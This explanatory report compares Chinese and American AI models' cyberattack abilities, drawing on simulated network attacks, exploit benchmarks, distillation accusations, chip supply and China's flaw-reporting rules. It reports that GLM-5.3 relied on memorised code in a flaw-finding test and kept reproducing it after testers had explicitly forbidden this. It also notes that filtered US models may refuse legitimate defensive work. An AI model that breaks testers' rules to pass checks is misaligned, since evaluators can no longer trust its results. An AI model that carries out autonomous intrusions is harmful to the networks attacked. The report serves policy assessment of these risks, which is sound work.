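One success in ten attempts is weak evidence of Kimi K3's long-run success rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. For seven successes in ten, it runs from 35 to 93 per cent, so the two ranges overlap. The average number of steps is better evidence of a gap because every attempt contributes to it, including those that fail.

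A success rate of 10 per cent could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since twenty attempts would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. In a real network, though, the failures might set off alarms. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for suspicious behaviour, and its designers made sure that a path to the goal exists. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

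Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, has tracked the same progress with its own simulated attacks, CyScenarioBench. At the end of 2025 no publicly tested model could complete any of them. American models began to succeed in early 2026. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but never finished one. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to finish one, according to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long tasks than to a lack of security knowledge.

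GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, so the results don't give an exact ratio, but a difference in difficulty would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. GLM-5.3's count is also generous, because one success was enough to complete a scenario.

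A Chinese test also put an American system first. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, built at Fudan University, and on a separate set of web applications. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex tool did best, but it solved only 31.7 per cent of the network tasks and 16.1 per cent of the web application tasks. Some of the networks had active defences, including honeypots, which are fake targets that reveal an intruder. The systems triggered these defences and often failed partway through a long attack. Even the best system was far from reliable, so the high American scores on undefended ranges do not show that a system can consistently break into defended networks.

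### Finding new flaws in mature software

Zhou's worry about "one-way transparency" mainly concerns flaws that nobody has found yet, which are the hardest to test for because there is no list of correct answers.

Z.ai says it and Chinese security teams used its models to find more than 2,400 flaws in 269 open-source projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 were of medium or high severity and that some were about 40 years old. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, only 53 of the flaws were public when Z.ai announced them, so outsiders could check about 2 per cent of the total. Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview in April were similarly hard to check.

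Human review also makes a big difference to such counts. Z.ai counted the flaws its model found after experts had removed duplicates and false findings. CyberGym used AI agents to look for new flaws and recorded 759 crashes, which led to only nine confirmed zero-days. A large count therefore means little until someone has checked the findings, and counts can't be used to rank two models unless both searched the same software.

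Irregular has tried to test this ability more directly by giving models open-ended research tasks on real targets. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 solved any, although both made some progress.

The best evidence that GLM-5.3 can find and exploit serious software flaws comes from a competitor. Researchers at Anthropic used the model to search a browser for flaws, and it found several previously unknown ones in the engine that runs web code. It combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer when the visitor opened a malicious page. Kumari reports that the researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. The browser result is impressive because browser engines are among the most carefully examined software. But skilled people were working with the model, and the session doesn't establish what it could have found alone.

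Chinese models have also helped find flaws in encryption. In February 2025 China started an international competition to design its own post-quantum encryption, and in September 2026 it published 119 proposals for researchers to attack. Researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China collected 556 security findings from the first two months. They credited Chinese AI models with helping to discover 63 and rated 25 of those critical. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that a Z.ai model contributed to 56 of the 63.

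Chinese models contributed to about 11 per cent of the findings. This share doesn't measure their ability, because it also depends on how many researchers chose to use them. The proposals were new designs that few people had examined, and some of the weaknesses were in the proposals' software rather than their mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet already relies on and that experts had studied for much longer. The Chinese findings show real ability in this field, but they don't show that Chinese models can match what OpenAI and Anthropic did.

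### How testers turn scores into months

People who compare the two countries often want a single number for the lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival that scores about the same. To calculate it, testers have to combine results from tests of very different difficulty.

CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the whole set of results. A model with ability a solves a task of difficulty d with probability

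p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

On this scale, 400 more points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task 20 per cent of the time has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A model 400 points better has odds of 2.5, so it succeeds 2.5/3.5 of the time, or 71 per cent. Another 400 points would raise that to 96 per cent.

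In an evaluation published in May, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. This lag was measured across five fields, including mathematics and science, and isn't specific to hacking. The only cyber test consisted of puzzles in which a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 32 per cent of them, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5.

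The lag in hacking alone looked shorter by the summer. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June, similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6 from February. UK AISI reached the same conclusion with 70 short tasks, ranging from some suitable for a technical beginner to others requiring more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five.

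On "The Last Ones", however, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses these results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. UK AISI trusts the 4-month figure more because it has many more short tasks than cyber ranges.

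Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags differ. CAISI's assessment of 17 September used four tests and put the model about four months behind the American frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mythos Preview appeared a little over four months before GLM-5.3 was announced on 14 August. If both estimates count from that announcement, only CAISI's implies that GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview.

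A lag of a few months can also hide a large gap in ability, because progress is uneven. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in June, but during those months Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which reached nearly three times as many milestones on ExploitBench. UK AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. By Anthropic's figures, GLM-5.3 mostly repeated it a few weeks later.

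### Why the results conflict

In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2's agentic abilities as rivalling those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two weeks later, CAISI found it clearly weaker than both at hacking. Such differences have several causes, which don't all favour the same country's models.

Some models remember the code in the test. Irregular put new flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that code recalled from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can look for what changed, which is much easier than understanding why a line is dangerous. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though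 Irregular had explicitly forbidden it.

Memorisation can make a model perform better on familiar software than it would on a company's private code. Irregular has observed it in closed models too, so it doesn't necessarily favour the Chinese ones. GLM-5.3 also did well on A Security's newly built applications, where it could not have memorised the answers. Still, Chinese developers' own results deserve caution. The tests DeepSeek selected put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones, found a lag of eight months. Memorisation, distillation from American models or a favourable choice of tests could each explain part of that difference.

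Limits on time and tokens also affect the comparison. On ExploitGym, Mythos 5 led GLM-5.3 by 76 tasks after two hours and by 117 after six, so a short test would have understated its lead. A time limit also penalises a model that runs on a slow service. Lee and Brumley limit the number of turns for this reason, and Z.ai adjusted its ExploitGym results for speed. To check whether its own token limit had distorted the comparison, UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task, and the Chinese models still matched the same American ones.

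Chinese models would look better under a limit on money instead of tokens. UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at "The Last Ones" costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated runs help only if the model sometimes gets past a difficult step.

Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full ability, a problem known as weak elicitation. UK AISI made no special effort to tune the Chinese models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The software around a model can matter as much as tuning. In a test by the security company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, level with some closed models, while Claude Opus solved 35 inside Graphistry's own agent system. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* cites this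 as evidence that tools can change the outcome. UK AISI and CAISI could not run their full set of tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Its overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wide margin of error, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes.

The government tests also compare the Chinese models with American ones that few people can use. CAISI switched off the American companies' outer safety filters to measure the models' maximum ability, but the public versions keep those filters and may refuse the same work. Testing without the filters is the right way to judge what an American agency or a Glasswing partner could do. For an ordinary defender, a weaker model can be more useful if the stronger one refuses to help, as Hugging Face found in July.

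Finally, many of the testers have an interest in the result. Z.ai wants customers, and A Security sells the kind of agent system it used in its test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who carried out Anthropic's tests, argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that Z.ai released one without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if governments and customers come to see open ones as dangerous. But a company would not normally want to advertise that a much cheaper rival had almost caught up with its famous model.

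Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench, and UK AISI and CAISI, whose interests differ from Z.ai's, jointly gave it 24 per cent. This agreement makes Z.ai's score of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 on the same test more believable. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent in CAISI's July report, so Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 also fits Anthropic's finding that the two models are close.

### April's frontier and December's

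By the time Anthropic published that finding, Mythos Preview was nearly six months old and no longer the best American model. Mythos 5 had replaced it in June and scored 78 per cent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, far ahead of GLM-5.3. That month OpenAI also improved GPT-5.5-Cyber, which then outperformed Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios. GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine out of ten attacks, came later. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses in the internet's cryptography with models they have not released, so public tests probably understate the American lead.

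A model at April's level is still very useful to a Chinese company that wants to search its own software for flaws. But it would not end the "one-way transparency" that Zhou complains about, because an American company or intelligence agency could search the same software with a newer model and find flaws that GLM-5.3 misses.

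## How independent the Chinese models are

A country's AI is independent to the extent that no foreign government or company can take it away. Nobody abroad can switch off GLM-5.3, because companies in China can keep its weights and run it on their own computers. China's access to a successor is less certain, because Z.ai needs chips, computing power, training data and a way to test the new model, and foreign governments and companies can still restrict parts of this supply.

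| Layer | What China has | What foreigners could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Designs from Huawei and others | Advanced memory, chipmaking machines, Nvidia's chips |
| **Computing power** | Domestic data centres and capacity rented abroad | The rented capacity |
| **Base model** | Several large models trained by Chinese companies | Chips for training the next one |
| **Training data** | Its own text and exercises, plus answers from American models | New answers from American models |
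| **Running the model** | Weights stored on Chinese computers | Chips for serving more users |
| **Testing the model** | Public tests and some Chinese ones | The best American models, for comparison |

### A producer with foreign suppliers

In *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey also divide independence into layers, asking which parts of AI a state controls and at what cost. They estimate that running an open-weight model on domestic computers for sensitive government work costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Staff who can test and operate such models cost tens of millions a year. Many states can afford this, but hardly any can train frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars, and a state that wants to keep up must keep spending more every year.

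Woodward and Rogoyski call China and the United States "producer states", which together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, but add that even these two rely on foreign lithography machines and on factories in Taiwan. This dependence hurts China more, because Nvidia can order its chips from Taiwan while Huawei increasingly has to use less advanced Chinese factories.

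The two researchers also point out that a determined state can always match last year's best models, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. China is closer than that in hacking, where its best models are roughly four to seven months behind American ones.

Frontier AI has been compared with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China built their own systems. The comparison explains why China wants its own models, but it makes independence look easier than it is. A navigation system remains useful even if a rival's is more accurate, whereas a model that finds software flaws loses much of its value once a rival has a better one. China would therefore have to catch up again every few months.

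### How one model learns from another

Training data has caused the most argument, because American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of taking some of it from American models. This technique, called distillation, is common and often legitimate. American developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models.

To distil Claude, a Chinese developer first needs access, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese labs go through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

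The developer then sends huge numbers of questions about the skill it wants, such as repairing a large program. It may also ask for the reasoning behind each answer, because the steps are useful for training. It keeps the good replies and discards the bad ones, which is fairly easy in programming because it can test the code by running it.

Finally, the weaker model practises predicting the replies, one token at a time. For a reply made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training tries to reduce the error

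error = −ln p(y₁) − ln p(y₂) − …

where p is the probability the weaker model gave to each token after seeing the question and the reply so far. A token to which it gave a probability of 10 per cent adds 2.3 to the error, and one to which it gave 80 per cent adds only 0.2. After enough examples, the weaker model tends to work through similar problems the way the stronger one does.

A developer can also use the stronger model to grade answers, which produces the rewards needed for reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude do this using a list of criteria.

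Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from patchy evidence that distillation might reduce the computing power needed for a broadly capable model several-fold. That would narrow the gap between Chinese and American developers but probably not close it, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distillation can reduce the computing power needed by much more when the goal is a single narrow skill.

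A model can learn only so much by imitating another. When developers distilled DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 62 per cent on a set of hard science questions, compared with R1's 72 per cent, and a version with 1.5 billion scored 34 per cent. Imitation is also a poor substitute for practice on long tasks, so a developer still needs exercises and a lot of trial and error, as in the post-training of GLM-5.3.

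### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The exchanges mainly targeted programming, tool use and long independent tasks, skills that also make a model good at hacking.

Anthropic said it had identified the labs from internet addresses and from data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax during its campaign, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make the accusation credible, but outsiders would need the account records to check it. Anthropic also has an interest in the accusation, because it competes with these companies and supports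 American chip controls, and it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for those controls.

The three cases differ greatly in size. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of text from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into another model. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, DeepSeek got only a little over 1 billion. Anthropic's figures are therefore evidence that Claude could have made a real difference to MiniMax's models, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek's success depended on it.

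Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators dated 10 June. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters report. Anthropic warned that distillation would help China reach the level of Mythos Preview sooner. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the campaign again targeted programming and independent work. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to stop.

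The dispute over Kimi K3 is more public. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "entirely unfounded" (The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

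Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Moonshot must have set a world record by distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 quotes the reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

Xia was right that nobody could build K3 from scratch in that time. But Fable 5 had also been available for three days in June, before the US directive, and a developer can add new material late in post-training. If Moonshot had collected answers as fast as Alibaba allegedly did, it would have gathered more than 11 million exchanges in 18 days. The dates therefore make it unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable, but they don't rule out a smaller contribution.

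K3 also calls itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported in The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's answers. It doesn't show which version of Claude they came from or how Moonshot got them, and some may have come from the many Claude conversations that people post online.

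Less evidence is available about Z.ai. Anthropic did not name it in its accusations in February and June, but outsiders don't have the company's training data, so they cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 learned from American models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why K3 failed to complete any exploits in the government tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model distilled from Claude would be trained on many examples of Claude's programming but very few of its attacks. It could then do well on general tests and badly on exploits, as K3 did. The simpler explanation is that Moonshot gave K3 little practice in writing exploits. Either way, GLM-5.3 became good at exploits only a few weeks later, and Z.ai could hardly have copied much of that skill from a service designed to refuse such requests. Hacking may therefore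 be one of the skills for which Chinese developers depend least on answers from American models.

### Whether Chinese labs would stall without American models

Founder Park, the outlet that wrote of "protection money", expected trailing labs to fall further behind if they couldn't distil the best American models. In ChinaTalk's translation, it added that these labs would also struggle to learn how those models work.

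GLM-5.3 seems to refute this. Z.ai took about four months to come close to Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, even though Anthropic never sold that model to the public. But Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on sale that summer, so a Chinese lab that got around the bans could learn from models that were very good at programming, a skill closely related to hacking. Amazon's researchers had also shown in June that the filters were imperfect. GLM-5.3 is good evidence that a lab can catch up without access to the leading hacking model, but it shows much less about what would happen if every leading model disappeared from the market.

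A rough calculation suggests that losing distillation would delay Chinese developers rather than stop them. If distillation halves the computing power a developer needs, one without it would have to wait about eight months for better methods to make up the difference, based on the trend that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. If distillation cuts the need to a quarter, the wait would be about 16 months. Both figures are probably too high, because developers could keep the answers they already have, learn from older models or buy more chips.

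Founder Park's worry about secrecy has some basis too. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, several other developers built their own within months, although little about its design was public. They knew that the idea worked and could try the product. A model that stays inside a company gives rivals fewer clues. OpenAI and Anthropic used such unreleased models to find the weaknesses in the internet's cryptography, so the situation Founder Park described has partly arrived. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, predicted in June that China would soon have a model of the Mythos class, but he had been less confident earlier. Epoch AI quotes him as saying then that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

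### The largest Chinese training runs

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) it takes. As of 20 October 2026, the largest Chinese runs had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026). No released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶. The largest known run anywhere, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate, 25 times the Chinese figure. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so this ratio exaggerates how much more computing a good American model needs.

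The best evidence that China can do such training without Nvidia comes from Meituan, a company best known for food delivery. It says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The size of the run follows from a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LongCat uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. That works out to about 1 × 10²⁵ training operations, half as many as in the largest Chinese runs.

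Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds Meituan's account plausible. The company said its chips had less memory than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia chip, which suggests it used Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar. 50,000 of those chips could have finished the training in about 33 days. But nobody outside Meituan can verify that the training went as smoothly as it says, and LongCat is a competent model, not a leading one.

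DeepSeek's case is less clear. The company adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that it did some of the training on them. But Cunningham found no proof that DeepSeek used them for pre-training, the long first stage that produces the base model. A senior US official claimed in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip.

Other evidence also suggests that domestic chips are still unusual in pre-training. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examines what six companies wanted from applicants. ByteDance, for instance, advertised for an expert in CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia's chips, but in another advertisement gave priority to people who knew Chinese chips. The researchers' best guess is that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large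 models on them. Z.ai has trained an image model with 16 billion parameters entirely on Chinese hardware, but GLM-5.3 is nearly 50 times that size.

Computing power would be a problem even if every Chinese developer switched to Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest training chips could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, while the same number of Nvidia GB300s could theoretically do it in five. The final training run may be only a fifth or less of the work, because developers first have to test designs and data on smaller models. With slower chips, Chinese researchers can therefore run fewer experiments and must wait longer for results.

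### What is foreign in a Huawei chip

A chip designed in China can still contain foreign parts. When specialists took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts in large numbers, and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

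The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply the processor with data quickly enough to keep it working. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a third of them with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Nvidia should make 5.9 million much more powerful chips. Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022 in computing power, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, which would equal 23 million.

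With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even with ten times as much smuggled memory as China's usable domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

Making the processors requires lithography machines. US export controls keep the most advanced ones out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. Until then, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Huawei compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one machine, which takes more space and networking equipment.

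Huawei runs a large data centre in Inner Mongolia with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Bought, rented and smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has computing power equal to 2.8 million H100 chips, about an eighth of the world's total, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of it comes from Chinese chipmakers and from cloud services that Chinese companies use remotely. Legal imports and smuggled chips account for smaller but still important shares.

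Washington now lets Nvidia sell China the H200, a less advanced chip than the GB300, but the two governments' rules conflict. American regulators require Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Nvidia says it is effectively shut out of the Chinese data-centre market.

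Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power for independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s delivered in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself before 2028 or 2029. They would also make Chinese developers more dependent on a supplier that Washington controls.

Chip smuggling became a political scandal in the United States in the autumn. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a complicated supply chain and said the chips got there through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips or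 broken export rules.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. US officials accuse one of its former executives of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of its inspections were blocked, but had found no proof that the company smuggled chips to China. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

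The testimony is strong evidence that smuggling happens, since Huang had strong reasons to deny it. But it doesn't show how many chips reached China or whether any of them trained a leading model. The most specific claim about such training concerns Kimi K3. Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Huang disputed the White House's account (Stan 2026, *White House*). If Kratsios is right, Moonshot depended on a foreign location as well as foreign chips, and Thailand or the United States could try to end the arrangement.

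### Running and testing the models

China is closer to independence in running models than in training them. To produce each token, a chip mainly has to read the model's parameters from memory, and Huawei is less far behind in memory speed than in calculation speed. Cunningham estimates that three to five Ascend chips can replace one of Nvidia's best for running models, compared with eight to ten for training. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had an allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips. According to Cunningham, these could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's current users and do much of its post-training.

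China is still short of computing power. Moonshot had to stop accepting new users a few days after it launched Kimi K3 for lack of it. The shortage also affects security work, because a thorough search for flaws needs many chips. The government could reserve chips for such searches in an emergency, but it cannot quickly create the capacity to train a much better model.

Testing requires little hardware by comparison. Chinese developers can use Fudan University's simulated networks and public tests from abroad, such as ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. But China lacks authorised access to Mythos 5 and to the unreleased American models. Chinese testers can measure how good their own models are, but they have to rely largely on scores that Americans choose to publish to estimate the size of the gap.

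### Why chips are harder to copy than models

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli explain in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) why advanced weapons have become so hard to copy. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to match Britain's new battleships. A modern fighter has far more parts, which have to work together under extreme conditions, so a small mistake in one can ruin the aircraft. A country that has stolen the plans still needs suitable laboratories, suppliers and experienced engineers to copy it. Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people acquire it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. The paper's main modern example is China's struggle to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive spying.

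Their argument applies well to chips. China has been able to study TSMC's processors and Korean memory for years, but it still cannot make equivalents in large numbers. The argument applies partly to training, because keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks takes experience that published papers cannot supply. Companies that copy others' methods also have to find out which ones work. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs.

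Anyone who obtains a finished model's weights has a perfect copy of the model, while someone who steals a fighter jet gets one aircraft and no factory to build more. Even without the weights, a rival can learn from a model's answers, and some of what it learns may be the kind of tacit skill that Gilli and Gilli thought plans could not convey. Programmers can also find mistakes faster than aircraft engineers, because they can run thousands of tests in the time it takes to prepare one test flight. These differences help explain how Chinese developers can be only months behind in models while Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by about four years.

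## How the Chinese state uses the flaws and the models

When a Chinese model finds a software flaw, the software's maker can repair it, which protects Chinese users, or the security services can keep it secret and use it to break into foreign systems. Since 2021, Chinese law has let the government learn about many flaws early, and some of that information reaches an intelligence service. Outsiders know much less about how often Chinese hackers use those flaws, or whether AI has given them more flaws to use.

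### The 2021 rules

In July 2021 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, its internet regulator and its police ministry jointly issued rules on software vulnerabilities. The rules took effect that September, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes them as current law. They put different duties on software makers and on people who find flaws.

A maker that learns of a flaw in its product must check it, repair it promptly and report it to the industry ministry within two days. The maker must also warn its users and any supplier whose component is at fault (Duan and Xie, 2021, *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). A maker that refuses to comply can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or about $74,000.

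Someone who finds a flaw in another company's product has no clear duty to tell the government. The rules only encourage finders to notify the maker and the official databases. But finders may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they first go through the maker and the two ministries. They also may not publish attack tools, or give unpublished details of a flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

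The duty to report may be wider in practice. In December 2021 regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a free software component that Alibaba had not made. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) take this as a sign that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's code. Even if the finder tells only the software's maker, a maker that does business in China must tell the ministry within two days. Cary and Del Rosso therefore describe "near total collection" of the flaws discovered in China. That phrase is probably too strong for flaws in open-source projects run by volunteers abroad, who have little reason to report to Beijing.

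Beijing presents the rules as a safety measure. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) summarises their stated purpose as ensuring that makers repair and disclose flaws in good time and help users protect themselves. Some of the rules, such as the limits on publishing a flaw before it is repaired, resemble what careful researchers already do.

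The two-day deadline is more unusual. The European Union requires a report within 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to The Tribune's *What the PHP flaws tell us about China's cyber defence environment*. The security expert Dmitri Alperovitch called the Chinese deadline "the most troubling part of the law" in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Katie Moussouris, who helped create the industry that pays researchers for reporting flaws, was more worried that other governments would copy it. Each would then have a large store of unrepaired flaws that its enemies could steal.

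### From the ministry to the security services

The industry ministry does not publish the reports it receives. It must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT runs a second database and passes its contents to partner organisations, which are supposed to use the information in security products.

Cary and Del Rosso found three partners with links to hacking. One is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. The third is a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies both attack and defence.

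State Security also collects flaws more directly, through its own vulnerability database. Private companies that want to be official supporters must supply it with flaws. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The number of supporting companies rose from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership requirements that these companies must together submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical.

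Documents support both routes, but it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that State Security uses the flaws for attack. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with hacking missions would be negligent not to use the flaws they receive. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states as fact that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

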